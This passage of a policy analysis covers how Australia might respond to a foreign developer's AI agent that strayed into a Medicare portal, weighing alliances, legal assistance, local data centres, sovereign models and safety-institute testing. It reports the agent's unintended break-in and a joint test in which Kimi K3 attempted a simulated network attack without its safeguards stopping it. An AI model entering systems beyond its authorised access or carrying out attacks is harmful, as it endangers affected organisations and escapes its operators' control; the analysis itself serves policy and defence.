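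Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. In June their cyber agencies issued a joint "call to action" urging organisations to use AI for defence and take five practical steps, such as testing their incident response and dealing with outdated systems (Information Age, *Call to action*). Besides this advice to defenders, the agencies would need a rule for stray agents that whichever of them hears first tells the affected country the same day. The rule would cost almost nothing, but it depends on the developer telling somebody. In August there was still no American guidance that OpenAI should report a case like this one.

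**Mutual legal assistance** lets investigators in one state formally ask another state to obtain evidence for them. Australia has a treaty with the United States, and a newer agreement lets Australian investigators order some electronic data directly from American providers in serious criminal cases. Both are for criminal matters, and HeadTopics reports that there was no police investigation to support a request.

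OpenAI was also voluntarily giving the affected organisations technical information, according to ITPro. A formal request would matter more with a company that refused to cooperate, but it could take months. Many treaties also let a state decline a request if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, and an unintended break-in may not be one.

Australia wants local data centres partly so that AI would stay available during a conflict or a diplomatic rupture, according to HeadTopics. They would also help after an incident, because investigators could use an Australian warrant to get access to the machines and any logs on them. But a developer could still run its riskier tests abroad.

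Running a model in a local data centre might not secure access either. The June directive covered foreign users anywhere in the world, so an American model running in Sydney would have become unavailable too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which concludes in an index of national AI projects that national data centres built to escape American cloud platforms mostly move a country's exposure to another layer of American technology.

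Data centres also burden local residents, and protests against them are already widespread in Australia. According to Piper Alderman, the parliamentary committee on AI wants data centres to provide their own power and proposes a licence with national standards on power, water and location. The committee does not specify who would issue the licence.

A country can train its own model, as South Korea and India are doing with local data, partly to reduce the risk of losing access to foreign models. Keeping up with the leading developers would cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, according to projections given by Woodward and Rogoyski. The necessary cluster of 100,000 chips would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion and draw at least 130 megawatts, compared with about five for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

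They recommend the more modest step of running an existing open model on machines the country controls, for government and essential services. This would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The government should keep its own copy of the weights, because a foreign supplier can shut down a download service as easily as it can close an account. It also needs enough hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run its Kimi K3 model.

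This fallback wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agent out of the portal, but afterwards investigators could use their own model if a commercial one refused to process malicious code. Much routine defence, such as sorting logs and prioritising patches, doesn't need a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think that a country with limited resources would almost certainly get more protection today from spending on basic security than from training a model.

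### What exists for incidents that cross borders

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links the public bodies that test advanced models. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) names Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea among the countries involved, and reports that Australia would join. Sharing the testing makes sense because few countries can afford to do it alone. Britain's institute had a budget of £66 million a year at the time.

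One example of such cooperation is the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so customers wouldn't normally get the same results from them.

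Any government could use those findings to prepare, but they would be less useful during a break-in, when a government needs to know whose agent is responsible and how to stop it. Under the Australian committee's idea, the network could evaluate developers that train abroad. That would give the institutes a larger role, but still in prevention.

Other international efforts are also better suited to learning than to emergencies. The OECD's AI policy site, which carries *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, hosts a monitor of AI incidents and hazards worldwide and the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, through which developers can voluntarily report how they manage risks.

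On 21 September, more than twenty countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed a call by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The call is not binding, but a group of that size could adopt common conditions for market access, which would give its smaller members more leverage than they have alone.

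None of these arrangements seems designed to handle an urgent call from a hospital in one country about an agent running in another. Woodward and Rogoyski propose secure channels for sharing attackers' methods, along with legal protection for developers that disclose incidents. Those channels could also carry warnings about stray agents if they were staffed day and night.

### When nobody abroad will help

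Nobody can recall the copies of an openly released model. A model as large as Kimi K3 will usually run at a specialised cloud provider, which could suspend the user's account, but a small model can run on private hardware in any country. Computertrends reports that Australia's planned rules include compulsory evaluation of open models. Officials could learn from this what a model can do, but not who is running it.

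Some states won't help because they are behind the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate reported in October that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia or its allies, according to The Straits Times. Asking such a state for an agent's logs would be pointless and might reveal how much the victim knows.

Friendly governments may also hesitate to share warnings. Under the American programme for hacking foreign criminals, a company whose agent strayed into an Australian network would have to tell a federal centre in the United States. The centre might not warn Australia for fear of exposing a secret operation. Allies could agree beforehand to at least name the affected system and advise disconnecting it, without explaining how they knew.

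Gruetzemacher points out that containing an AI system that has spread across borders requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics aside. Breaking into a foreign data centre to stop an agent would be very hard to justify for an incident as small as the Medicare one. If Services Australia had noticed the agent in June, it could have blocked the agent's traffic and taken the portal offline without asking anyone abroad.
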